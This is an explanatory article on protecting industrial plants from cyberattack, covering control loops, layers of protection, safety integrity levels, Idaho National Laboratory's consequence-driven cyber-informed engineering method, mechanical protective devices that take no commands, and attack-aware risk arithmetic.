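# Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering and protection that software cannot command

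## How industrial plants are controlled and protected

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is a method for protecting power stations, chemical plants, waterworks and similar sites from cyberattack. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed it. Engineers who use it assume that a capable attacker will get into a plant's control computers, and they look for ways to rule out the worst physical outcomes whatever those computers then do. They often choose a device that takes no commands, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when pressure climbs too high. Other engineers put more trust in safety software, and some now let controllers trained by machine learning run parts of a plant. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what a plant's computers do and what can prevent a wrong command from causing an explosion.

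### The control loop

Picture a steel vessel that holds gas at high pressure. A compressor pushes gas in, and gas leaves through a valve at the outlet. The plant runs best with the vessel at 80 bar, about 80 times atmospheric pressure, and the vessel's designers rated it for 110. (The numbers for this vessel are invented, for illustration.)

A control loop holds the pressure near a target of 80 bar, called the setpoint, while demand downstream rises and falls. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts of such a loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures the pressure. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and calculates a correction. An actuator, here the motor on the outlet valve, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again.

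Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers dominate this work, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. If $e$ is the measured pressure minus the setpoint, a PID controller changes the valve opening by

$$u = K\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

The first term responds to the present error. With $K$ at 2% of valve travel per bar, a reading of 83 bar opens the valve by 6%. The integral term adds up past error, so even a small persistent offset eventually produces a correction. The derivative term responds to how fast the pressure is changing. An engineer chooses $K$, $T_i$ and $T_d$, and anyone who has these three numbers can work out what the controller will do.

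A loop's setpoint may come from another loop above it or from an operator at a screen. NIST gives cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. In the example, a supervisory program might move the vessel's setpoint between 75 and 85 bar as demand changes, while the pressure loop below it adjusts the pressure to match whatever setpoint it receives.

In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, Lampe and Gold (2025), of Idaho National Laboratory, sort threats to the loop by whether they alter the controller's inputs, rewrite its algorithm or change the command on its way to the actuator. A false reading of 70 bar is enough to misuse the loop, because a controller that is working correctly will respond by closing the outlet valve to bring the pressure "back up".

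### Programmable controllers

Digital controls have replaced mechanical ones in much of industry, largely because they cost less and perform better. The usual device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer with a memory that the user can program. Engineers load instructions into it from a workstation, and a single PLC can run PID loops, timers, counters, logic and communications.

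A refinery or a power station has too many control loops to run them all with separate, uncoordinated controllers. Such sites use a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects data from them. Many of these systems also connect to the company's business network so that managers can see production figures. Operators of pipelines and electricity grids, which spread over long distances, use a related arrangement called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA).

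NIST puts the working life of industrial control equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers. Software updates need thorough testing and often an outage that the owner has to plan days or weeks ahead, so known flaws can remain for a long time. Engineers can improve a control rule because it is stored in programmable memory, but anyone else who gains write access to that memory can change the rule too.

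### Layers of protection

Competent designers do not rely on the control loop alone. The main standard for safety systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition, IEC (2003), since revised, describes a plant's protection as a set of layers around the process.

Protection begins with the design of the process. If the owner buys a compressor that cannot exceed 100 bar, overfilling cannot burst a vessel rated for 110 bar, so the vessel needs no separate protection against that. The IEC asks for this kind of inherently safe design wherever it is reasonably practicable.

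Normal control, the loop just described, comes next. Its ordinary operation prevents most trouble, but IEC gives it little credit as protection. An analyst may credit an ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of less than ten, and may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. IEC is cautious partly because control system failures often start accidents.

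At 90 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator is supposed to act. *Functional Safety* (2008), the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of IEC's guidance on applying IEC 61511, allows an alarm and human response to be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten without meeting the full standard. That credit depends on a written response, a trained operator and enough time to act. If the alarm is to lower the risk reduction required of the next layer, its sensor must also be separate from any control sensor whose failure could cause the problem.

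At 100 bar, the safety instrumented system (SIS) stops the compressor and shuts the inlet valve. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip. An SIS has its own sensors, its own safety controller (the "logic solver") and its own valves or breakers, and it serves only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. It can also enforce interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds. For example, an interlock can prevent the compressor from starting while the outlet is shut. After a trip, the SIS normally holds the safe state until someone resets it. The gap between the running pressure of 80 bar and the trip at 100 bar is the operating margin.

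A relief valve opens at 110 bar. A spring holds it shut until the gas pushes harder than the spring, so it needs no signal to open. A safety instrumented system (SIS) can do the same job here, since both stop the pressure from rising past a stated value. In its guidance, the IEC leans towards the valve, and an owner who prefers instruments needs sound reasons that will withstand a regulator's challenge. Reasons it accepts include limited capacity in the flare (the stack that burns off vented gas) and some heat-releasing reactions.

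The last layer of protection is containment, meaning the vessel wall, the pipes and whatever surrounds them. A vessel that exceeds its rated pressure does not always burst, because manufacturers often test vessels above their rating. It may leak instead, though a leak of flammable gas can still start a fire. If containment fails, only emergency response remains, first on the site and then in the surrounding community.

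### Why the layers must be independent

Engineers rate a protective layer by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work on an occasion when the plant needs it. The reciprocal is the risk reduction: a layer with a PFD of 0.01 stops 99 dangerous events in 100, so it cuts the risk by a factor of 100. If the layers fail independently, the frequency of the accident is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by each PFD in turn:

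$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{initiating}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots$$

Suppose that pressure control on the vessel fails once in eleven years, that the alarm has a PFD of 0.1, and that the SIS and the relief valve each have a PFD of 0.01. The vessel then exceeds its rating about once in a million years. Now suppose that the control loop fails because its pressure transmitter sticks, and that the alarm and the SIS read the same transmitter. Neither will respond, so only the relief valve is left, and the vessel exceeds its rating about once in 1,100 years, even though the quality of each part is unchanged.

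*Spotlight on Safety*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines a layer of protection as one that must be effective, auditable, and independent of both the initiating event and the components of other layers. AIChE's list of core attributes for such a layer also includes access security and management of change.

The guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted includes an example of why the risk reductions of two similar systems can't simply be multiplied. An SIS with redundant parts reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Two of them together reduce it by less than the product, roughly ten million, because both may use similar technology, follow the same flawed specification, be maintained badly by the same crew or freeze on the same cold night. If just 1% of the failures in one system also disabled the other, the pair would fail together more than thirty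 times as often as multiplication predicts. The guidance suggests pairing the first system with a simpler one built from different components, although the combined reduction would still be expected to fall somewhat short of the product.

An attacker can also be a common cause of failure in both systems, because a person who can write to the control system and the SIS can create the dangerous condition and remove the response to it in a single intrusion. According to NIST, engineers historically kept the SIS physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network connection. Some modern designs, known as integrated control and safety systems, let the two communicate, which gives operators a better view of the safety system's state. IEC permits this exchange of information as long as it does not compromise the safety function.

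### Safety integrity levels

IEC sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that the plant needs only rarely, the PFD sets the level:

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

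A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve, not to any one component. SIL 4 is rare in the process industries. If a design needs it, IEC advises changing the process or adding other layers of protection instead.

Much of a PFD comes from faults that nobody has noticed. A shut-off valve that has rusted in place looks the same as a good one until someone tries to close it, so plants run proof tests to reveal these faults. As a rule of thumb, the average PFD of a single device is half its rate of hidden failure multiplied by the time between tests. With one hidden failure per hundred years and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.005, which is in the range for SIL 2. Testing every four years instead raises it to 0.02, which is in the range for SIL 1.

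These numbers describe random hardware failures. The software firm itemis points out that mistakes in a specification or in software are hard to express as this kind of probability, which is why the standards also set requirements for the development process at each level. The numbers are even less applicable to deliberate attacks. A PFD of 0.001 covers worn parts and failed circuits, but an attacker who has rewritten the safety controller's program can make the controller fail with certainty, whenever they choose.

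A device without software is not necessarily more reliable. "Non-programmable" means that physics or wiring fixes the device's response, so no message or code can change it. In an IEC example, a system with one switch, relay logic and one valve has a PFD of 0.0077, a risk reduction of about 130, compared with 3,300 for the software-based system. Software alone doesn't account for the difference, because the software-based system also has three transmitters and two final valves. But the example shows that protection immune to hacking can still fail more often than programmable protection.

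### Learned controllers

A learned controller gets its rule, called a policy, from training on data or in simulation, whereas an engineer writes the rule for a PID controller. The policy takes the state of the plant, such as pressure, temperature and compressor speed, and outputs an action, such as opening a valve a little further. In reinforcement learning, the training method most relevant here, the controller receives a numerical reward at each step, which might be higher for making more product and lower for using energy or straying from a target. A training program adjusts the policy over many trial runs to increase the expected total reward.

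Bloor and colleagues explain the idea with a toy process that has a few levels of temperature and concentration. From a medium temperature, the action "high coolant flow" leads to a low temperature nine times in ten; otherwise, a disturbance leaves the state unchanged. The policy has to do well on average across these random outcomes. For safety, they require the state to stay within bounds with at least a stated probability, $1-\delta$. A common version of the method meets its limits only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

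How much a learned controller matters to safety depends on what its output connects to. It matters less when it only gives advice. In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and human operators vetted and carried out its recommendations. The operators found this laborious, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). A later version sent its actions straight to the local control system, which checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

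A learned controller may instead choose setpoints and leave conventional control loops to track them. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses one that Lademann and colleagues deployed on a real industrial energy system. The controller acted every 180 seconds and chose from a few preset actions. A storage unit, for example, could charge or discharge at a fixed rate, or idle. A mask on the controller's actions kept the combined heat and power units running for at least three hours at a time. These restrictions made operation steadier but reduced the possible savings.

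A learned controller has the most authority when it moves valves and motors directly, in place of a PID controller. Bloor and colleagues report that many researchers prefer to use learning to tune or extend the PID controller rather than replace it. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies at home and in six other countries say that plants currently use predictive models in their operational layers and large language models mostly in the business networks above. Some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies and balancing loads.

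Writing setpoints is often much safer than moving valves, but only if something limits the setpoints. A pressure loop that tracks its setpoint perfectly will track 120 bar as well as 80 bar.

### Three positions

Engineers disagree about how much of a plant's protection should be independent of software. Lampe and Gold, like others at Idaho National Laboratory, argue that designers should limit the worst physical consequences with engineered mechanisms that still work after the digital defences have failed. Defenders of programmable protection argue that a separate, tested and well-secured safety controller can be trusted to protect the plant, including against hazards that a relief valve cannot handle. Developers of learned controllers, including Gamble and Gao, argue that these controllers can safely run equipment directly if software keeps them within set limits and operators can take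 over at any time.

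## The case for engineering out the worst consequences

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory spent years finding and closing security flaws in American energy systems before they concluded that nobody could patch them all. They decided that plants needed a physical backstop to limit the damage from a successful attack. The laboratory's 2007 Aurora test had shown them how bad that damage could be when a few keystrokes wrecked a large generator. CCE began as a research project in 2016 with $300,000 of the laboratory's seed money, according to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), a history the laboratory published itself.

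Curtis St. Michel, one of the method's creators, took the idea to the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which encouraged the team to prove it with an industry partner. Florida Power and Light volunteered its systems for the first pilot. The team planned an attack on them as an enemy would, then identified engineering changes that would stop such an attack from spreading through the whole network. Andy Bochman, a strategist at the laboratory, said in an interview for CyberWire's *A new approach to mission critical systems* (2018) that the utility's engineers were working out how to protect an important machine before the laboratory's staff could suggest anything. By then a second pilot was under way with the Defense Department.

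Bochman did much to publicise the method. He wrote about it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018, drawing on Mike Assante, who had set up the SANS Institute's training in industrial control security. In 2021 he published a book on it with Sarah Freeman, a control systems analyst at the laboratory.

CCE is part of a wider programme, cyber-informed engineering (CIE), which aims to design physical systems so that cyberattacks do limited harm. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) recounts that the department set out a national strategy for CIE in 2022. CIE has twelve principles, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* gives engineers questions to ask about each one at every stage of a system's life. Engineers can ask these questions about any design, whereas CCE takes much longer and deals only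 with the few events that could ruin an organisation.

One of the twelve principles covers engineered controls, which are design features that limit the physical effect of an attack. In *Restoring Trust*, a chapter of their book, Bochman and Freeman rank the options using a scale from workplace safety. The best option is to eliminate the dangerous capability, followed by substituting a less dangerous one, placing barriers between people and the hazard, and setting rules and procedures. Personal protective equipment ranks last, and they put ordinary cybersecurity controls at that level.

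### The assumed attacker

Bochman summarizes the starting point of consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) as "if you're targeted, you will be compromised." In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) tell a team to assume that the attacker already has physical and network access, including every password and use of the plant's distributed control system. The attacker also understands the equipment well enough to disrupt it and can obtain any tools and expertise needed. In the preface to Idaho National Laboratory's *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, Bochman adds that this attacker has been inside unnoticed for some time and intends to misuse functions meant only for trusted operators.

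Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering assumes that an attacker has already broken in, so the analysis leaves out the odds of a break-in. Some security specialists dispute this step. The analysis therefore doesn't count a firewall as protection, but it does count a spring-loaded relief valve, because an attacker can't use software to hold the valve shut.

Bochman wants owners to keep their ordinary security, which still stops lesser attackers and protects everything that CCE does not cover. CCE covers only the handful of functions whose loss for more than a day or two would put the organisation out of business.

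### Phase 1: choosing the events

A CCE team begins consequence prioritization, the first of four phases, by agreeing on a threshold of harm that the organisation could not bear. For an electricity company, this might be an outage on its transmission system that costs more than $1 million to repair. The team then lists events that would cross the threshold. Freeman and colleagues advise including accidents, human errors and natural disasters, because a list of familiar cyberattacks would omit subtler kinds of sabotage. Afterwards, the team removes any event that nobody could cause by cyber means.

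Some of the most useful prompts concern shared dependence. Several gas-fired power stations may rely on one pipeline, which often belongs to another company. A utility may have put the same model of smart meter in every home, so a worm that spread from meter to meter could use the meters' built-in disconnect function to cut customers off.

The team scores each surviving event on six criteria, giving 0 for no effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. In the laboratory's example for the electricity sector, losing supply to customers for less than a day counts as low and for five days or more as high. High on safety means that people may die, and high on cost means possible bankruptcy. Engineers and specialists chose a weight for each criterion, which gives the formula

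$$\text{Severity} = \frac{3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + 1C}{70} \times 100\%$$

Here $A$ is the area affected, $D$ the duration, $B$ the breadth of the attack (how widely the targeted technology is used), $I$ the owner's loss of confidence in the system's integrity, $S$ safety and $C$ cost. An event that scores 5 on every factor gets 70 points.

Freeman and colleagues demonstrate the formula on a real accident. A new power plant was running three gas turbines and adding a steam turbine when an interruption to its power supply knocked out the control system, and the steam turbine tripped. A heavy rotor takes a long time to stop, and its bearings need oil until it does, but neither the auxiliary oil pump nor the emergency pump started. The turbine lost all its lubricating oil while it was still turning, which damaged the bearings, rotor, seals and blades. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income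 came to $30 million.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 | The utility could supply customers by other means |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 | Recovery took more than a month |
| Breadth of attack | 3 | 3 | 9 | Several systems, and perhaps other plants, were open to the same failure |
| System integrity | 2 | 3 | 6 | Managers would have to assume a compromised system until investigators cleared it |
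| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 | Some risk to staff on site |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 | Financial recovery would take years |

The total is 38 points out of 70, or 54%. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who could trip the turbine and keep both pumps off would cause the same damage.

The scoring formula adds up effects, so several moderate ones can outweigh a single terrible one. An explosion that kills several workers but scores low on the other five criteria gets 22 points, or 31%, and ranks well below the turbine. Raising the weight on safety to 3, normally the maximum, brings the explosion only to 36%. A team can avoid this problem by keeping every potentially fatal event on its list whatever the score, but the formula does not require this.

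Missing information can also change the score. When a team knows too little to score a criterion, Freeman and colleagues suggest dropping it and dividing by a smaller maximum. They drop breadth, integrity and cost in turn, and the turbine's score stays at 53% or 54% because it had scored 3 on all three, close to its average. Dropping duration lowers the score to 42%, and dropping area raises it to 64%.

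Team members often disagree about scores too, and Freeman and colleagues advise them to discuss the outliers and record their reasons. They also allow a team to change the weights if the first results are too close together, which means a team could adjust the formula until the event it favours ranks first. They present the final number as a way to rank events for senior managers, who then confirm the list. The number is useful for that purpose as long as nobody treats 54% as a measurement. The events that remain after this process are the organisation's high-consequence events.

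### Phases 2 and 3: planning the attack

In the second phase, system-of-systems analysis, the team learns everything it can about the equipment behind each event. It works backwards from whatever would have to fail. For the turbine, the team would begin with the two oil pumps and trace what starts them, what powers them and who can alter either. The search also covers suppliers, contractors and maintenance staff, as well as manuals, drawings and access lists.

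The team looks for what St. Michel calls unverified trust, meaning reliance on a person, product or connection that nobody has checked. In the 2014 Havex campaign, attackers exploited this kind of trust by altering software updates for industrial equipment. The victims' own update routines then carried the malicious code to machines that had no internet connection.

By the end of this phase the team has written down much of what a saboteur would need. The laboratory's manual warns that the data could serve as a roadmap for an attacker, and it calls for a protection plan before collection starts, with access only for people who need it. The data needs protection even though the method assumes the attacker already knows the plant, because that assumption is a deliberate worst case. The manual accepts that real attackers start with large gaps in their knowledge, which a stolen CCE file could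 fill. The laboratory maintains that leaving the data uncollected is more dangerous, which is plausible if the owner acts on the findings, but an owner who does not may end up worse off than before the analysis.

In the third phase, consequence-based targeting, the team turns this knowledge into attack plans. For each target, the team describes how the attacker would reach it and what they would do there, in order. The plan also specifies what would trigger the malicious code, such as a date, an outside signal or a particular state of the process. The team then lists what the attacker would need to obtain beforehand and the easiest place to find it. If a controller's model number appears both in a confidential drawing and on the vendor's website, the team cites the website.

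One of the manual's examples shows how specific these plans can be. A variable-frequency drive controls the speed of a motor, and engineers program it to skip frequencies at which the machinery would vibrate dangerously. The security researcher Reid Wightman found that many drives let a remote user rewrite this setting, so an attacker could make the motor run at a speed the engineers had programmed the drive to skip.

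Most events have many possible attack routes, and no team can follow them all. Under the manual's method, the team looks for places where these routes converge, as the branches of a tree do at the trunk. Oberhaus describes a recent case in which the laboratory and a large gas company asked how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power stations. They started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

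### Phase 4: protections and mitigations

In the last phase, the team decides what to change. The laboratory separates protections, which make it impossible to cause the event by cyber means, from mitigations, which help an owner detect, slow or recover from an attack. A team should look for a protection first.

In the laboratory's example, a PLC controls a pump that fills a storage tank. An attacker who controls the PLC can keep the pump running until the tank overflows. A separate float switch inside the tank protects against this by physically disconnecting the pump from its power supply when the liquid lifts the float. The pump then cannot run, even if the attacker keeps sending the command.

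The switch's wiring matters as much as the float. If the switch only sent a high-level signal to the PLC, an attacker could program the PLC to ignore it, and the tank would be no safer than before. The guarantee covers only overfilling by cyber means. An attacker could still drain the tank, someone standing beside it could jam the float, and the float could stick on its own.

Mitigations offer less certainty, but they are often all an owner can manage. The laboratory's manual describes a Ukrainian power company that found an intruder in its corporate network months before the attacks that blacked out parts of the country in December 2015. The company failed to remove the intruder completely, yet it escaped the attack, possibly because it had become a nuisance to the attackers. None of the companies that lost power had noticed anything beforehand. A CCE team lists the things an attacker must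 obtain, and it can plan for this kind of detection by setting tripwires around them. Bochman also favours putting a trusted person back into a process that a company has automated, although he concedes that attackers can deceive people.

Senior managers decide which of the proposals to carry out. Freeman and colleagues accept that there may not be enough money or staff for some of them, and they ask for a cost-benefit review because any change to a plant can introduce new risks.

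Because CCE allows mitigations, a company can complete all four phases without making any physical changes. Dale Peterson, a specialist in industrial control security, made this complaint in *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021). He found much to like but was disappointed that CCE was not mainly a way to reduce consequences. In his reading, it starts with the physical events, continues with a very detailed but traditional security assessment, and ends with fixes that may be equally traditional. He proposed instead listing the high-consequence events that a cyberattack could cause, then finding a way to make each one less harmful.

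The float switch supports Peterson's point. It works however the attacker reached the PLC, so an owner can see that the tank should have a float switch without mapping the network. The long middle phases are more useful where no such device exists, because an owner who must rely on detection has to know where to look. They can also expose a false protection, such as a float switch that a contractor has quietly rewired through the PLC. But the owner of a small waterworks with a few tanks and pumps would probably find most of the same fixes in much less time with Peterson's version.

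### Cost, results and adoption

Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) describes a full exercise as lasting nine to twelve months and involving six to twelve of a company's engineers, operators and security staff. They attend four to six on-site meetings of two or three days each, and eight to twelve shorter video calls. Their combined time equals one or two full-time jobs, or between nine months and two years of one person's work. This estimate excludes the laboratory's own team and the cost of building whatever the exercise recommends.

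Idaho National Laboratory reserves its consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering engagements for organisations it considers highly critical to national security. Others can run the process themselves after taking a free course sponsored by the Department of Energy, according to the laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*.

There is little evidence that the benefits of CCE justify the effort. No known published study compares outcomes at sites with and without it. Oberhaus calls the Florida pilot a success that changed how the utility ran its digital systems. The product entry in R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* describes the method as "transformationally effective" in its pilots. Neither gives a measurement, and the laboratory is both the source for Oberhaus's claim and the developer of the product in the R&D World entry.

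In July 2024 the laboratory asked researchers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, how to measure the value of CIE as a whole. They included Freeman, who by then worked there. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification* (Rebori-Carretero, Graham and colleagues, 2024) examined five existing approaches and found that none suited every case. Victims of cyberattacks rarely publish detailed losses, and it is hard to find two organisations that are similar except that only one has adopted CIE. The best case for measuring reduced losses would be a single organisation that suffered a serious attack, added up the damage, adopted CIE and then suffered a similar attack.

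Rebori-Carretero and colleagues devised a scale that grades an organisation from low to high on each of the twelve principles, and they recommended further work on it. The grades could show how thoroughly an organisation had adopted CIE, but an organisation could score well without having prevented anything.

Some of the missing evidence is easier to get than this suggests. An engineer can test a float switch without waiting for an attack, by ordering the pump to run, raising the float and seeing whether the motor stops. The result shows whether an attacker who controls the PLC can overfill the tank. It is harder to test whether CCE teams choose the right events, or whether owners build what the teams recommend. A public count of the protections companies installed after an engagement would help answer the second question, and the laboratory could presumably compile one.

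Oberhaus reports that the CCE programme received more than $40 million in federal funding between 2018 and July 2025. By then, the laboratory had carried out more than 35 training and security engagements with large American utilities and defence sites and licensed the method to 11 companies. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the wider CIE programme had five utility partners in November 2024, and 305 people from 164 organisations had joined its community of practitioners. A working group of the International Society of Automation was writing CIE concepts into a security profile for energy control systems.

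CCE and CIE have federal funding, but their place in the main security standards is still under negotiation. On 20 May 2026, Benjamin Lampe presented the laboratory's case to NIST. In *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*, Lampe (2026) treated information security as purely preventive and engineering as the response to physical risk. He also said that there is a gap in NIST's control families, which are its groups of recommended security measures, and that the term "engineering control" needs to be defined.

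## Protective devices that take no commands, and the case for them

Devices like the float switch that cuts the power to an overfilling pump are much older than industrial computers. In most of them, the dangerous condition supplies the force that ends it. High pressure lifts a disc, or high speed throws a weight outward. An attacker who controls every computer on the site still cannot send a command to the disc or the weight.

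### How the devices work

In a relief valve, a spring presses a disc down over an opening in the vessel. The gas pushes up on the disc with a force equal to its pressure $p$ times the disc's area $A$, and the valve opens when

$$pA > F_{\text{spring}}$$

A pressure of 10 bar, or 1,000,000 newtons per square metre, pushes on a 10 cm² (0.001 m²) disc with a force of 1,000 N, roughly the weight of a 100 kg person. A spring that presses back with the same force keeps the valve shut below 10 bar and lets it open above that. The valve closes again once the pressure has dropped. A technician sets the spring force by turning a screw that compresses the spring. With a disc of the same size, the 110-bar relief valve on the vessel described earlier would need a spring force of 11,000 N.

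A rupture disc is a thin metal membrane that covers an outlet and bursts at a chosen pressure. It has no moving parts to stick, but it can't close again, so the vessel keeps venting until the pressure is gone or someone shuts a valve.

Turbines need protection against speed. If a generator suddenly loses its load while steam keeps flowing, the turbine accelerates and can tear itself apart. A mechanical overspeed trip uses a small weight, often called a bolt, that sits in the shaft with its centre of mass slightly off the axis. A spring holds it in. With mass $m$, offset $e$ and angular speed $\omega$, the bolt starts to move when

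$$m e \omega^2 = F_{\text{spring}}$$

A turbine that normally runs at 3,600 revolutions per minute might have a 0.1 kg trip bolt, held in by a spring, with its centre of mass 1 cm from the shaft's axis. For the bolt to trip at 110% of normal speed (3,960 revolutions per minute, or 415 radians per second), the spring must hold it with a force of about 172 N. At normal speed the bolt pulls outward with only 142 N, so it stays in. Once it moves, its offset grows and so does the outward force. If the spring's resistance rises by less than 17 N per millimetre, the bolt flies all the way out. *Spring-Based Cybersecurity*, an article from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, describes how the bolt then strikes an arm mechanically linked to the steam valve, which closes.

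Many newer machines have electronic rather than mechanical overspeed protection. Koelsch (2020) reports in *Cybersecurity Lessons from Safety* that MIT researchers found a small power plant vulnerable to cyberattack because it relied on software, not a mechanical device, to keep its turbines within their limits.

Mechanical stops limit how far a valve can travel. A collar on the stem of a cooling-water valve might keep it at least 20% open even if the actuator receives a command to close it. The engineer has to choose a minimum that cools the equipment in the worst case, and operators then can't go below it even when they have a good reason to.

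Other devices use electricity but no program. In a hardwired relay loop, a current runs through several switches in a row to a coil that holds a valve open. If any switch opens, the current stops and a spring shuts the valve. A broken wire also stops the current, so it causes an unnecessary shutdown rather than disabling the protection. Changing the loop's logic means rewiring it.

Temperature doesn't produce enough force to move a large valve, so engineers use a current-monitor relay. A transmitter converts the measurement into a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If 4 milliamps represents 0°C and 20 represents 800°C, then 600°C gives 16 milliamps. An analog relay in the circuit compares the current with a fixed threshold and opens a contact when the current crosses the threshold.

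### Finding where a plant needs one

Owners of hazardous plants usually have a list of what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), operators, engineers and safety staff divide the plant into sections and work through deviations such as high pressure or reverse flow, recording the causes, consequences and safeguards for each. US regulators require some form of hazard analysis at every plant that poses a significant hazard, and the owner must revalidate it every five years.

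Kenexis proposes going through the study again with an attacker in mind. The team marks whether a command from the control system could produce each cause. A failed control loop counts, but a worker opening a hand-operated valve doesn't. The team then marks whether a command could disable each safeguard. If even one safeguard can't be disabled this way, the team moves on to the next scenario. If commands could produce the cause and disable every safeguard, and the consequence is severe, the team recommends adding a safeguard that no command can affect.

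The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) published an account of this method under the name "security PHA review" (PHA stands for process hazard analysis). A 2017 ISA technical report includes the same search for scenarios in which an attacker could reach the cause and every barrier. Dale Peterson (2019) reviewed a book on the method and thought the procedure really was that simple. He later complained that CCE could end in ordinary security fixes, and proposed a shorter version of CCE that is close to this method.

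In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, Edward Marszal, the president of Kenexis, applies the check to a reactor that removes impurities from a chemical by reacting them with hydrogen. The reaction gives off heat, so the plant injects cool hydrogen between the beds of catalyst. If the valve for this hydrogen closes, the next bed gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat. Soon the remaining injections can't cool the reactor fast enough, and the vessel and its piping fail.

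The plant has three safeguards: two alarms that require an operator to act and one function of the safety instrumented system (SIS). Marszal marks all three as reachable by an attacker. An attacker who controls the distributed control system (DCS) could close the hydrogen valve, silence the alarms and freeze the operator's screen at its last good reading. The attacker could also hold the SIS output in its normal state so that the shut-off valve never moves.

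The next step depends on the consequence. Marszal first supposes a fire that could kill one person. The owner's criteria require the second of four security levels in the industry's cybersecurity standard. Ordinary measures can meet that level, so the team adds nothing. In a variation, a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the site, and the criteria require the fourth level, which most plants could reach only through difficult and expensive changes.

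A relief valve can't help, because the danger is heat, and a stronger vessel can't either, because the runaway has no maximum temperature. Marszal's team therefore builds an analog copy of the SIS function. A second temperature sensor feeds its own analog transmitter and a current-monitor relay. The relay's contact is in the 24-volt circuit that keeps the shut-off valve open, so the relay can close the valve even when an attacker has frozen the SIS.

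The copy closes the same shut-off valve as the SIS, so a valve that has rusted open defeats both. The owner can therefore count the copy as independent of an attacker but not of a stuck valve. The result of the check also depends heavily on the owner's criteria. In Marszal's example, they leave ordinary cybersecurity as the protection against a fire that could kill someone. Elsewhere, Kenexis recommends at least one mechanical safeguard for every high-consequence scenario that a control system failure could start or, if that isn't possible, another measure such as secondary containment. Under that rule, the smaller fire would get extra protection too.

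### The arithmetic of an attack

The example vessel shows how much an unreachable device is worth. Suppose something starts to overpressure it once in ten years, and its layers have the same failure probabilities as before:

| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 0.1 a year | The attacker causes it |
| Alarm fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| SIS fails | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
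| Vessel exceeds its rating | 0.000001 a year | 0.01 per attack |

If an attacker causes the event and disables every programmable safeguard, only the relief valve can still prevent overpressure, and it fails one time in a hundred. Without the valve, every such attack would succeed. Even with the valve, one such attack a century would make overpressure a hundred times as frequent as it would be from accidents alone.

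The 0.01 probability of valve failure covers random faults, and how closely real valves match it depends on failure data and testing. Repeating the attack on the same vessel gains the attacker little, because a sound valve will probably work again. But if the attacker overpressures 100 vessels at once and their valves fail independently, the chance that at least one valve fails is 63%.

### Whether attacks have probabilities

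Many practitioners object to calculations like these. Engineers can measure a transmitter's failure rate from thousands of similar transmitters, but attackers choose their targets and change their methods. Alexander Horch of Hima, a maker of safety systems, told Koelsch that functional safety deals with random errors, whereas attacks exploit weaknesses and so resemble systematic errors.

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) try to calculate anyway in *Cyber LOPA*, by extending layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the multiplication in the table's accident column. They add attacks as another kind of failure and drop the assumption that the control system and the SIS fail independently, because an attacker can get from one to the other through the data link between them.

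In one example, a chemical reactor could overflow. If the analyst ignores attacks, the safety instrumented system (SIS) has to reduce the risk by a factor of 113. The required factor rises to 500 if a direct attack on the SIS succeeds with a probability of 0.003 and an attacker who has already compromised the control system gets across its link to the SIS with a probability of 0.043.

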